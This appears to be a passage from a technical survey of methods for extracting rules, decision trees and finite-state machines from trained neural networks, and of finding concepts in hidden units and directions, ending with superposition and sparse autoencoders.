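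Three levels would be enough to distinguish codes such as (0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0) in the eight-item network described earlier, if training has produced values that cluster around 0, 0.5 and 1. But more levels mean more combinations. Ten hidden units with three levels each have 59,049 possible states, so the method relies on pruning and on most combinations never occurring. A new input may also produce a value between two clusters, which reintroduces the rounding error.

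### Proving a rule with bounds

In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun extracts rules without rounding. His validity interval analysis assigns each unit a range of possible values and narrows these ranges until they contradict each other or stop shrinking. The method relies on the activation function preserving order, so that applying the function to the ends of a range of input sums gives the ends of the range of outputs, and applying its inverse converts a range of outputs back to a range of sums.

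To prove that the original exclusive-or network gives the answer "yes" whenever x₁ is between 0.6 and 1 and x₂ is between 0 and 0.4, the analysis assumes that the output is at most 0.5 and looks for a contradiction.

In the forward phase, x₁ + x₂ must lie between 0.6 and 1.4. The sum for h₁, including its bias, is therefore at least 1, and the sum for h₂ is at most −1, so h₁ is at least 0.731 and h₂ is at most 0.269. These bounds alone are inconclusive because they allow an output slightly below 0.5.

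In the backward phase, an output of at most 0.5 requires h₁ − h₂ to be at most 0.5. Given the bounds so far, h₁ must be at most 0.769 and h₂ at least 0.231. Inverting the logistic function turns these conditions into x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.62 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.38. No input satisfies both, so the claim holds for every input in the range, including those that leave the hidden units unsaturated.

Thrun finds rules by starting from a single input and widening its ranges for as long as he can prove that the rule still holds. Every resulting rule is exactly true of the network. The analysis can miss correct rules, though, because it treats each layer of weights separately and its bounds may be looser than necessary.

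Thrun applied the method to a network with five hidden units that predicted a robot arm's position from its joint angles. The rules had to separate safe positions from those in which the arm would hit a table. One rule required only that the second joint be at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°, and it covered 17.1% of all configurations. But the first 10 rules together covered 30.2% on average, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and 10,000 covered only 84.4%. The remaining configurations were close to the curved boundary between safe and unsafe, which no finite number of such rules can cover completely.

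The proofs pass through the hidden layer, but the finished rules refer only to joint angles and safety. They describe the network's behaviour, and Zilke classifies the method as pedagogical in a thesis on rule extraction.

### The network as an oracle

TREPAN, the method of Craven and Shavlik, describes a network with a decision tree, which classifies an input by applying a series of tests. The tree starts as a single leaf that gives the same answer for every input. TREPAN then repeatedly replaces the leaf with the highest value of

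reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those for which the leaf's answer matches the network's. A leaf that receives 30% of inputs with 80% fidelity scores 0.06, so TREPAN expands it before a leaf that receives 5% with 50% fidelity, which scores 0.025.

To expand a leaf, TREPAN first finds the single condition that best separates the network's classifications, then tries to improve it by adding conditions to make an M-of-N test. Ordinary tree-learning programs have few examples left in the lower branches, but TREPAN can generate new inputs that satisfy all the tests above a leaf and have the network classify them. It therefore bases each choice on at least 1,000 cases. It stops when nearly all the inputs at each leaf belong to one class, or when the tree reaches a size limit (15 tests in these experiments).

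Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns decision trees directly from data. The networks had at most one hidden layer, with up to 40 units. All the percentages are for examples that were not used to train the networks or build the trees.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
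| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

C4.5 built its trees without access to the networks, so their agreement with the networks provides a baseline for TREPAN's fidelity. Given the accuracies of the trees and the networks, the two must have agreed at least 81.4% of the time on the voting data, 84.4% on protein-coding DNA and 55.5% on heart disease. TREPAN's 94.1% fidelity on heart disease is therefore more impressive than its 92.4% on protein-coding DNA. TREPAN's trees were also more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, which suggests that they captured something the networks had learned and C4.5 had missed.

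*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) also applies TREPAN to groups of networks and to a network that controlled elevators. TREPAN works on all of these because it needs only their outputs.

### Networks with several hidden layers

DeepRED extended the decompositional approach to deeper networks. It learns decision trees that describe the output in terms of the last hidden layer, describes the conditions in those trees in terms of the previous layer, and continues back to the inputs. The trees can split hidden values at thresholds other than one half, but the rules multiply when the method combines them. If an output rule has three hidden conditions and each can be met in ten ways, it may expand into 1,000 rules. ECLAIRE, a later method, limits this growth by describing hidden conditions directly in terms of the inputs.

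*Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods with its own, which requires a special activation function. Each unit learns its own curve, a Bernstein polynomial, by adjusting a set of coefficients. The curve's value is a weighted average of these coefficients, with weights that depend on the unit's input, and it can rise and fall several times. The method divides the curve at its peaks, valleys and inflection points, and at some evenly spaced points. It turns each stretch into a condition that the unit's weighted sum lies between two limits, then combines conditions from different units into rules.

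The comparison uses telescope data with ten features, which a network uses to distinguish gamma rays from other particles. DeepRED and ECLAIRE extracted rules from a network with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units. The Bernstein rules in the table come from a smaller network trained to imitate the larger one. The method's penalty for overlapping rules was low in one case and higher in the other.

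| Method | Rules | Conditions per rule | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRED | 5,143 | 5.43 | 78.7% | 89.3% |
| ECLAIRE | 396 | 3.82 | 84.6% | 89.4% |
| Bernstein, low penalty | 44 | 1.86 | 84.4% | 91.8% |
| Bernstein, higher penalty | 24 | 1.87 | 82.8% | 94.6% |

DeepRED's rule count had a standard deviation of 9,799 across five runs, so most of the rules must have come from a single run. The Bernstein rule sets are much smaller, but the counts are not fully comparable because a single Bernstein condition can restrict a weighted sum of three features, and a separate decision tree classifies inputs that match no rule. The fidelity figures also refer to different networks.

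In another test, on census data about income, 45 Bernstein rules covered 85% of cases and were 87.2% accurate on them. On the remaining cases, the separate tree was 72.1% accurate and the network itself only 71.9%. As with the robot arm, a small set of rules covered the easier cases but not the harder ones.

The Bernstein rules only partly describe hidden representations. Their conditions come from the first hidden layer, whose weighted sums depend directly on the inputs. Their conclusions come from the class the network predicts for the training examples that meet those conditions, so the rules don't describe how the later layers work.

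*Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (Seidel and Borghoff, 2025) presents a method that includes every hidden layer. For each input, the method works backwards from the output, keeps the connections that contribute enough to a unit's sum, and records the result as a path in a decision tree. It then merges the paths for different inputs. The prototype can also process image-recognition networks, but the paper reports neither fidelity nor tree sizes. The claim of equivalence in the title is therefore unsupported, especially since the method discards many small contributions that could together change a unit's output.

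### Evolving short rule sets

Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, return to the oracle design. They generate 100 rule sets, score each by how often it agrees with the network, and recombine and randomly alter the better ones for 200 generations. An optional second goal rewards rule sets with fewer conditions. The networks have hidden layers of 32 and 16 ReLU units and classify medical data on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes.

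The second goal reduced the average number of conditions from between 39 and 197 to between 1.5 and 14, depending on the data. Accuracy usually fell only slightly, and sometimes it improved.

Kodavanti and colleagues report the rules' accuracy on new cases but not their fidelity, which can sometimes be calculated or bounded from the accuracies. In one breast cancer experiment, they trained the networks only on cases without extreme values. On new cases of this kind, the networks were 100% accurate and the short rule sets 94.7%, so fidelity was also 94.7%. On cases with extreme values, the rule sets were 92.5% accurate and the networks only 75.9%, so fidelity was at most 83.4%. Kodavanti and colleagues reasonably count the rules' higher accuracy as an advantage, but it also makes the rules a worse guide to what the networks do, because they don't reproduce many of the networks' errors. Smolensky's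 view also predicts that rules will describe networks less accurately on unusual inputs, but so does any account on which the rules roughly fit familiar cases.

### How far these tasks are from large models

Even recent experiments mostly use small networks and tables with named columns, such as age or blood pressure. Gonzalez observes in a thesis on deep networks that most extraction methods do not scale to networks with many hidden units and huge training sets. Negro and Pons (2024), in *Rule Extraction in Trained Feedforward Deep Neural Networks*, restrict their method to tabular data, exclude transformers (the architecture of today's language models), and say they have not tested it on data with many features.

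Large language models have billions of parameters and hundreds of layers (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*), and their individual units often respond to several unrelated concepts. A rule about such a unit would be hard to interpret even if it were exact. Gamal El-Din and colleagues encountered this problem in a small transformer that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. They successfully put Bernstein units into it, but they expect rules over its internal values to have limited meaning, because those values have no names comparable to "age" or "income".

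### Rule sets that are too long, and rule sets that compete

A faithful rule set may be too long to understand. Thrun doubts that compact and accurate rule sets exist for arbitrary networks, and writes that "neural networks are their own best description". His 10,000 rules support this doubt only for one curved boundary and one simple rule language, and a different language might give a shorter set. Towell and Shavlik suggest that M-of-N rules suit promoters because a protein can bond with the DNA at several sites, and enough of these bonds must form. No language gives short rule sets for every task, but a complete description may not be necessary. Someone operating the robot arm could rely on the single rule that covers 17.1% of configurations, because it is proved for all of them.

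Short rule sets have the opposite problem, since several may fit equally well. Suppose that patients in a dataset have a fever exactly when they have a fast pulse. Rules based on fever then have the same fidelity as rules based on pulse, even if the network uses only one of the two. TREPAN can distinguish them by querying the network on patients with a fever and a normal pulse. It generates such cases because it draws each feature independently of the others, subject to the tests above a leaf. But some of the patients it generates could never exist, and part of the tree may describe how the network treats them.

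## Finite-state machines extracted from recurrent networks

Unlike a feedforward network, a recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and computes new hidden values from each symbol and its previous hidden values:

new h = f(Wx + Uh + b)

Here x encodes the symbol, h is the list of previous hidden values, and f is usually a squashing function. Rules for such a network have to describe what it stores from earlier symbols as well as how it produces its output.

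The usual form for these rules is a finite-state machine, also called a finite automaton. It has a finite number of states and a table that gives the next state for every state and symbol. Some of the states are accepting, and the machine accepts a string if it ends in one of them. A set of strings that some finite-state machine can recognise is called a regular language. Parity needs only two states:

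| Current state | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Odd |
| Odd | Odd | Even |

The machine starts in "even", and "odd" is its accepting state. On the string 1101 it moves to odd, even, even and odd, so it accepts.

A parity machine's next state is the exclusive-or of its current state and the symbol it reads, so feeding the output of the hand-built exclusive-or network back in as x₁ produces a recurrent parity network. Its output settles at 0.007 for "even" and 0.992 for "odd", however long the string is. If all weights and biases are divided by ten, the output almost immediately stops depending on the starting state. After the network reads two 0s, its output is 0.432 whether it started at 0 or at 1.

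### How a squashing unit stores a bit

The simplest case is a single tanh unit whose only input is its own previous value:

x′ = tanh(wx)

A value of zero stays at zero. The curve has slope w at zero and is flatter everywhere else. If w is between 0 and 1, every starting value shrinks towards zero. If w is above 1, small nonzero values grow in size until the curve flattens, so the unit has two stable values, one positive and one negative.

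For w = 2, the stable values are about ±0.96. Starting from 0.1, the unit moves to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94. Starting from −0.1, it moves through the same numbers with a minus sign. The unit therefore stores one bit, the sign of its starting value. The slope at the stable values is 0.17, so a small error shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step. Adding −1 to the weighted sum once takes the unit from 0.96 to 0.72, and it then returns to 0.96. Adding −3 instead takes it to −0.80, and it then settles at −0.96.

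A linear unit cannot do this, because its value fades if w is below 1 and grows without limit if w is above 1, and every error persists if w is exactly 1. The squashing function, which prevented an exact change to concept coordinates, makes a discrete memory reliable here.

### Building a machine into a network

In *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) proved that logistic units can implement any finite-state machine for strings of any length. Their network has one unit per state and an output unit. Each weight multiplies the product of a state unit and an input unit, so it can represent one entry in the machine's transition table. A weight of H switches on the unit for the next state, a weight of −H switches off the unit for the old one, and every bias is −H/2.

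A unit that feeds back on itself in this way computes logistic(Hx − H/2), which has two stable values if H is above 4. This matches the threshold for a tanh unit, because rescaling turns the unit into a tanh unit with w = H/4. A network needs a larger H than a single unit does, because the units that should be off have small positive outputs, which add up when many states lead to the same next state.

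Omlin and Giles built a random 100-state machine into a network and tested it on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols each. Performance improved sharply as the weight strength, H, rose from 5 to 6, and the network made no errors when H was above 6.3. Their *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996) extends the tests to machines with 1,000 states. The value of H required was almost constant for random machines but grew with size for some extreme ones.

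The proof covers infinitely many strings, so the rules are more than a lookup table, which could be written for any finite set of inputs. A network of smooth nonlinear units can follow a short set of discrete rules exactly. The proof does not show whether training produces such networks, and Omlin and Giles report that trained networks often get worse on long strings because their internal states drift.

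### Reading a machine out of a network

Omlin and Giles's *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996) describes a method for extracting a finite-state machine from a recurrent network. The method divides each unit's range into q equal intervals, which splits the space of hidden values into cells. Each cell the network reaches becomes a state. Starting from the initial hidden values, the method feeds in each symbol separately and records which cell the network enters. It repeats this from each new cell, using the first hidden values that reached the cell, until no new cells appear. A standard algorithm then merges states that give the same result for every continuation of the string.

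They tested the method on a language defined by a random ten-state machine. The table gives average error rates for 25 networks with eight state units, trained on 1,000 strings, and for machines extracted from them with q between 2 and 10. It includes only machines that classified all the training strings correctly.

| Test strings | Networks | Smallest machines | Other machines |
|---|---|---|---|
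| Up to 15 symbols | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| 100 symbols | 4.61% | 0.02% | 2.00% |
| 1,000 symbols | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |

The smallest machines classified strings almost perfectly, but they described the language better than they described the networks. On the longest strings, they must have disagreed with the networks at least 4.5% of the time on average. Omlin and Giles chose machines that were small and agreed with the training data, and neither criterion favors machines that reproduce a network's mistakes. The smallest machines also needed enough training data to be accurate. With only 50 training strings, they misclassified about 40% of the test strings.

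The extracted machine also depends on q. One network yielded a different machine for each of q = 3, 6 and 8, and all three classified every training string correctly.

### Kolen's objection

Kolen (1994) argued in *Fool's Gold* that extracted machines can be illusions. In automata theory, two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Hidden values that are close together do not always meet this condition.

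Kolen's example is a network of three tanh units that outputs A or B depending on the sign of one unit. He started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, some points gave A and others B, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the full range of states the network visits. An extraction method that puts the starting points in one cell treats them as one state, although their later outputs differ. Smaller cells only postpone the problem, because the distances between points grow exponentially until they reach the limits of the space.

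Kolen also argued that an observer can create complexity by choosing how to divide the space. For example, an observer might watch a dot on a turning wheel and note at regular intervals whether it is on the left or the right. The record consists of alternating runs of "right" and "left" whose lengths differ by at most one. The records from wheels of many speeds form a language that no finite-state machine can recognise, because the length of each run depends on the length of the run before. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the same wheels produce a language of a still more complex class.

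Some researchers responded by changing the networks so that their states would be discrete. Zeng and colleagues computed the states with a step function from the start of training and kept the smooth activation function only for calculating weight changes. Das and Mozer made the network cluster its states while it learned. Kolen accepted that this can be useful for someone who wants a finite-state machine and will discard the network. But it does not help to explain an ordinary network, which was not forced to have discrete states.

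### When a partition is legitimate

*DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, part of an online text on recurrent networks, gives conditions for dividing a network's hidden values into regions that correctly represent a finite-state machine. Each machine state must have its own region, and each symbol must take every point in a region into the region of the correct next state. The network's initial values and outputs must also match the machine's. If these conditions hold, differences within a region never affect the output.

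The parity network meets this condition. Its "even" region contains all values within 0.2 of 0, and its "odd" region contains all values within 0.2 of 1. From anywhere in these regions, either input symbol leads to a value within 0.011 of the correct 0 or 1. The two-state machine is therefore exactly right for strings of any length, even if something disturbs the state by up to 0.18 at every step. In Kolen's network, small differences between states grow, and no division into a finite number of small cells satisfies the condition.

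Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave a theory of when extraction works. A network that behaves like a finite-state machine despite small disturbances must have separate regions of its state space for the machine's different states. As Blair and Pollack (1995) describe the result in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, extraction then succeeds if the state space is partitioned finely enough.

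Noise strengthens the case for finite-state descriptions. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved that networks with even a tiny amount of noise can reliably recognise only regular languages, under mild conditions on how the noise is distributed. Conversely, for every regular language over two symbols, some network recognises it perfectly despite any noise below a certain size. They also found a mistake in Casey's earlier proof of a similar limit, and Casey acknowledged the mistake in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*.

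Blair and Pollack tested whether trained networks meet the condition. They trained networks with two tanh units on seven small sets of strings devised by Tomita, which became a standard benchmark. The languages include strings without three consecutive 0s and strings with even numbers of both symbols. The analysis starts with two regions, "accept" and "reject", and splits a region whenever the same symbol takes points in that region to different regions. If the splitting stops, the machine is exact. A computer can only approximate this process on a grid, so they compared a 200 × 200 grid with a 500 × 500 one. A machine that keeps growing as the grid gets finer suggests that the network is not finite-state.

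All seven networks learned their training strings, but only four appeared to become finite-state. The other three still had not after 10,000 passes through the data, and the machines extracted from them grew from 264–341 states on the coarse grid to 806–881 on the fine one. One of the four changed in a single pass, which moved its weights by a total distance of 0.004. The analysis produced machines of up to 2,564 states before that pass, and the number of states stopped at four afterwards. Kolen's warning therefore applies to only some trained networks, and these cannot be identified from their performance on the training strings.

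Blair and Pollack's procedure also limits the observer's freedom to choose how to divide the network's states. The network's yes-or-no output determines the first division, and its future behaviour determines every later one. An observer of the wheel has no comparable basis for dividing its states.

### Learning the machine through queries

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) use Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, so they don't have to choose a partition in advance. L* learns a finite-state machine from the answers to two kinds of questions: whether a particular string belongs to the language, and whether a proposed machine is correct.

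L* can check whether the network accepts a string by running the network on it. It treats two beginnings of a string as different states if, when some continuation is added to both, the network accepts one and rejects the other. This is the definition of state that Kolen insisted on. For parity, the empty string and "1" lead to different states, while "11" leads to the same state as the empty string.

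Nobody can check a proposed machine on every string, so Weiss and colleagues compare it with a rough partition of the network's hidden values, which starts as a single region. When the machine and partition give different results for a string, the researchers run the network on it. They split a region if the partition was wrong, and if the machine was wrong, L* uses the string as a counterexample to revise it. Every counterexample is therefore a string on which the machine and network differ, but the search may miss some of these strings.

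The networks were LSTMs and GRUs (gated recurrent units, a related design). The method recovered the correct machine from GRUs trained on each of Tomita's seven languages, taking under two seconds each time. Weiss and colleagues also trained GRUs with 50 to 500 units per layer on random ten-state machines with three symbols. Eight of the nine extracted machines had 10 or 11 states, the other had 155, and average agreement with the networks was at least 99.8% on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. The older method, with each unit's range divided in two, did not produce a complete machine within 1,000 seconds and often created more than 60,000 states.

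Balanced parentheses are harder because no finite-state machine can handle unlimited nesting. With each counterexample, L* added one more level of nesting to its machine, up to a depth of eight, and the resulting machines agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. The search also found an unbalanced string that one network accepted. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training and 2,000 test strings correctly, yet it accepted the invalid string "25.net". The method failed to find a good machine for this network. After about three minutes it had proposed one with 134 states, which agreed with the network on the training strings at a rate close to chance.

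L* uses only the network's answers, but an exact machine would also describe the hidden layer. A recurrent network's hidden values are all it retains of the past, so input sequences that lead to different future answers must produce different hidden values. An exact machine with ten states therefore sorts all the hidden values the network can reach into ten classes. The values in a class need not lie close together. In one of Blair and Pollack's finite-state networks, the hidden values were scattered without visible clusters.

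Merrill and Tsilivis's *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) instead starts from example strings and merges states. This method also produced faithful machines for all of Tomita's languages. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extends extraction to lists of real numbers, for which a table with one column per symbol would need infinitely many columns.

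### What squashing does to memory

Siegelmann and Sontag proved in the early 1990s that recurrent networks with squashing units can simulate any Turing machine, and hence any computer program. The proof assumes unlimited precision, because the network stores a whole stack of symbols in the digits of one number, g. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, point out that adding a 0 to this stack replaces g with g/4 + 1/4. An ordinary 32-bit number can hold the result of only about 15 such steps.

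*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) notes that every recurrent network of fixed size is a finite-state machine if its values have finite precision. But a network of fifty units with 32-bit values could have up to 2^1600 states, too many for a useful description, so extraction is a search for a compact machine. The paper also warns that its proofs about extracted machines carry over to the original networks only under additional conditions.

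Weiss and colleagues found a more useful distinction in how networks count. A tanh unit has to fit its count between −1 and 1, so large counts become indistinguishable. A GRU has the same limit, because each new value is a weighted average of numbers in that range. An LSTM has memory cells that it updates as follows:

new c = (forget gate × c) + (input gate × candidate)

An LSTM bounds its gates with a logistic function and its candidate value with tanh, but it doesn't bound the sum that becomes the new cell state. When the forget and input gates are both saturated at 1 and the candidate is 1 or −1, the cell counts up or down by 1 at each step.

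An LSTM and a GRU were each trained to recognise strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100. The LSTM worked up to n = 256, and the values in its cells visibly tracked the count. The GRU made errors even within the training range, accepting strings with one b too many once n exceeded 38. The LSTM's count eventually drifted because its gates were not fully saturated, so it might, for example, add 0.99 for each a but subtract only 0.98 for each b.

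*A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (Merrill, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) analyses idealised saturated networks, in which all weights and biases are multiplied by a number that grows without limit, so that squashing functions become step functions. A saturated tanh network or GRU has a fixed number of possible states, however long the input. A saturated LSTM has more possible states as the input length n grows, and its memory is about log n bits, which is enough for counters but not for a copy of the input.

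Saturation is an approximation, and a saturated network can behave differently from the original. The exclusive-or network and the version with every parameter divided by ten have the same saturated form, but only one of them can track parity. Merrill and colleagues therefore also trained ordinary networks, whose performance on long strings broadly matched the predictions.

An LSTM that counts is no less symbolic than a finite-state network. It can be described by a short rule, "add 1 for each a, subtract 1 for each b, and accept if the total is 0 and no a follows a b," although a finite-state machine would need a separate state for every possible total.

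### State-space models and transformers

Similar questions arise for newer recurrent architectures, including state-space models such as Mamba, whose state updates are linear in the previous state. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) trains agents on tasks whose rules a known machine tracks. On two tasks for a four-legged robot, a linear classifier could read that machine's state from the network's hidden values with over 99.5% accuracy. On a task that required counting, accuracy was 94% and varied widely between runs. This is good evidence that the hidden values contain the machine's state, but a classifier can also find information that the network doesn't use.

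In the same work, Mamba achieved an average reward of 7.37 on the counting task, compared with 0.20 for an LSTM and 0.17 for a transformer. LSTMs can count in principle, so the result also shows that training does not always teach a network to do what its architecture allows.

Finite-state descriptions fit transformers less well, because transformers keep a separate set of hidden values for each symbol they have read. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) proves that the number of inputs this growing state can distinguish is exponential in the input length n, while the fixed-size states it considers hold only about log n bits. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) tests discrete descriptions of transformers against random processes whose true states are known. It also discusses work by Torre and colleagues, in which recurrent networks imitating such processes used continuous hidden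 dynamics to reproduce the random jumps between discrete states. A network trained on data from a discrete machine therefore need not have matching discrete states.

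## Looking for concepts in single units and in directions

Researchers also examine the values of hidden units directly, without first assuming that these values form discrete states. They run the network on many inputs, record each unit's value, and look for a property of the inputs that varies with that value.

### Family trees and letters

Geoffrey Hinton's family-tree network of 1986 was an early success of this approach. It learned facts about two twelve-member families, one English and one Italian, with identical structures. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", it had to name the people who fit. Every person had a separate input unit, so the input contained no information about nationality, age or kinship. These 24 units fed into only six hidden units. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts, and it answered the other four correctly in one run and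 three of them in another.

Only one person unit is on at a time, so a hidden unit's response to a person depends on a single weight and the bias. Hinton could therefore read the responses from the weights. One hidden unit distinguished English people from Italians, another tracked a person's generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. These properties help with the task, because all of an English person's relatives are English and a father is always one generation older. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart suggest giving all apes one part of their pattern in common and using the rest to tell them apart. Training produced a similar scheme for the two families.

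Sejnowski and Rosenberg, who designed NETtalk, found its patterns for vowels and consonants by comparing the states of all 80 hidden units. They averaged the hidden values for each of 79 letter-sound pairings, then used cluster analysis, which joins the most similar patterns first and continues until all of them form one tree. The highest branch of the tree separated vowels from consonants. Vowel patterns grouped mainly by letter, while consonant patterns grouped more by sound. Networks that started from different random weights ended up with very different weights but nearly the same tree.

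The last result favours describing patterns rather than units, since a description of NETtalk's individual units would have to be rewritten for every training run. Churchland and Sejnowski use the network as an example in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (1990), and they expect explanations of thought to refer to networks and systems rather than to individual neurons. But cluster analysis produces a tree from any data, even random numbers, and averaging hides how much the patterns for one pairing vary. In addition, NETtalk's output units stood for features of pronunciation, so its training targets already contained much of the difference between vowels and consonants. The nationality unit in Hinton's network is more surprising, because no input or output unit stood for nationality.

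Hanson and Burr reviewed analyses of this kind in *What Connectionist Models Learn* (1990). They argued that connectionist models are distinctive because researchers can use them to study systematically how learning and representation affect each other, not because they have distributed representations or lack explicit rules.

### Bands in bell-shaped units

Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues found unusually discrete hidden values in 1995, in a network that classified 576 short logical arguments by type and validity. Its units used a bell-shaped activation function instead of a squashing function:

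f(s) = e^(−π(s − μ)²)

The output is 1 when the weighted sum s equals μ and falls towards 0 on both sides. For each hidden unit, the researchers plotted one dot per argument. The unit's value set the dot's horizontal position, and its height was random to keep the dots from overlapping. The dots formed narrow vertical bands separated by empty space. The arguments in a band usually shared identifiable features, such as a particular connective, and the bands helped explain how the network classified them.

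A unit with weights 0.8 and −0.8, no bias and μ = 0 shows how bands can arise.

| x₁, x₂ | Weighted sum | Bell-shaped unit | Logistic unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0, 1 | −0.8 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 1, 0 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The bell-shaped unit has two bands, one meaning "the inputs are equal" and the other "the inputs differ", while the logistic unit has three bands for the same sums. No single order-preserving unit can separate equal from unequal inputs. Bell-shaped units may also encourage banding during training, because they respond strongly only to a narrow range of sums. To switch such a unit on for many inputs, training has to bring all their sums close to μ, whereas a logistic unit is on for any sufficiently large sum.

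Banding occurs in sigmoid units as well as bell-shaped ones. Berkeley and Gunay extended the analysis to sigmoid units in 2004, and a saturated sigmoid unit has two bands by definition, one at each limit. In the network that reproduced eight items with three hidden units, those units also took values near 0, 0.5 and 1. But when inputs are limited to 0 and 1, any unit can take only finitely many values, so some clumping is unavoidable. Bands are informative when there are far fewer of them than input patterns and the patterns in each band have something in common.

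Berkeley argued in 2000 that the bands were both symbolic and subsymbolic, and that symbolic and subsymbolic representations differ less than people think. Dawson and Piercey replied in 2001 that this conclusion was premature. In their networks, it was often hard to relate one band's meaning to the network's answer without also considering bands in other units. They also found that the property a researcher assigns to a band can differ greatly from the response the band produces in the network.

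### Readable does not mean used

Dawson and Piercey's second point applies to every purely observational study. Later layers may use a value for something other than the concept it tracks, or not use it at all, as with the copied unit in the first section, whose outgoing weight was zero. *J-Space*, an explainer on a recent tool for reading language models, therefore requires a way to identify a representation, evidence that it has a causal role, and evidence that the network uses the same representation in different contexts.

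In *Searching for Internal Symbols Underlying Deep Learning*, Lee and Vijayan (2024) collected the hidden values that image classifiers produced for 78 kinds of object, compressed them to three dimensions and sorted them into clusters, which they call symbols. They classified new images by looking up which labels usually accompanied each image's clusters. In the last layer they studied, this gave the right label about 80% of the time, compared with 1.3% for guessing. In the first layer of one network, ResNet18, it was right about 22% of the time. The clusters also predicted the networks' own answers.

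This is evidence that the hidden values contain the label, which is unsurprising so close to the output. It is weaker evidence for discrete symbols, because dividing a continuous cloud of points into small cells could give similar results. In the later layers, the method for choosing the number of clusters reached its upper limit of 1,000, and results hardly changed between 500 and 2,500 clusters. The tests also did not change a cluster to see whether the network's answer changed.

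### More concepts than units

In larger networks, researchers often found that a single unit did not correspond to a single concept. Anthropic (2023) cites a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Units that respond to apparently unrelated things are called polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping directions.

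A direction here is a pattern of activity, as in Smolensky's change of coordinates. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts as directions, that a concept's pattern is scaled up when the concept is more strongly present, and that the patterns of several concepts add up. If there are more concepts than units, many different sets of concept coordinates can describe the same state, but superposition can still work if only a few concepts are present at a time.

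Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains this with two units that represent five concepts as the corners of a shape. If the shape is a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart. When only "dog" is present, at strength 1, measuring the state along each direction gives 1 for "dog", 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for the other two. A threshold of 0.4 then correctly identifies "dog". But suppose "dog" and "heart" are both present, and "apple" lies between them. Their patterns partly cancel, giving 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for "apple", so the network would wrongly detect "apple".

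Random directions overlap less as the number of units grows. With 1,000 units, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.03, so a network can fit in many more than 1,000 concepts if it tolerates some noise. Anthropic's researchers trained a small network to store 400 features in 30 units. It used overlapping directions when each feature was rarely present, and stored fewer features when each was often present.

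A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions. It is a second network that takes a list of hidden values x, computes a longer list of features z, and reconstructs x from them:

z = ReLU(Ax + b), x̂ = Dz + d

Training reduces the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the features:

|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + ...)

Each column of D is the direction of a candidate concept. Many descriptions fit the same state, and the penalty determines which one the method picks. In the pentagon, "apple" at strength 1 is the same state as "dog" and "heart" at strength 1.62 each. The penalty is 1 for the first description and 3.24 for the second, so the method picks "apple". It also picks "apple" when a dog and a heart are actually present, which is wrong. The method therefore relies on few concepts occurring together.

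Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, and many features interpreted this way seem to have a single meaning. This doesn't prove that the network learned these concepts during training. Sparse autoencoders can score well on common summary measures even when applied to a network with random weights, perhaps because the network's inputs already have a similar structure. Comparing the results with those from an untrained network is therefore as useful here as it would be for Moisl's letters.

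### Why the units' own axes matter

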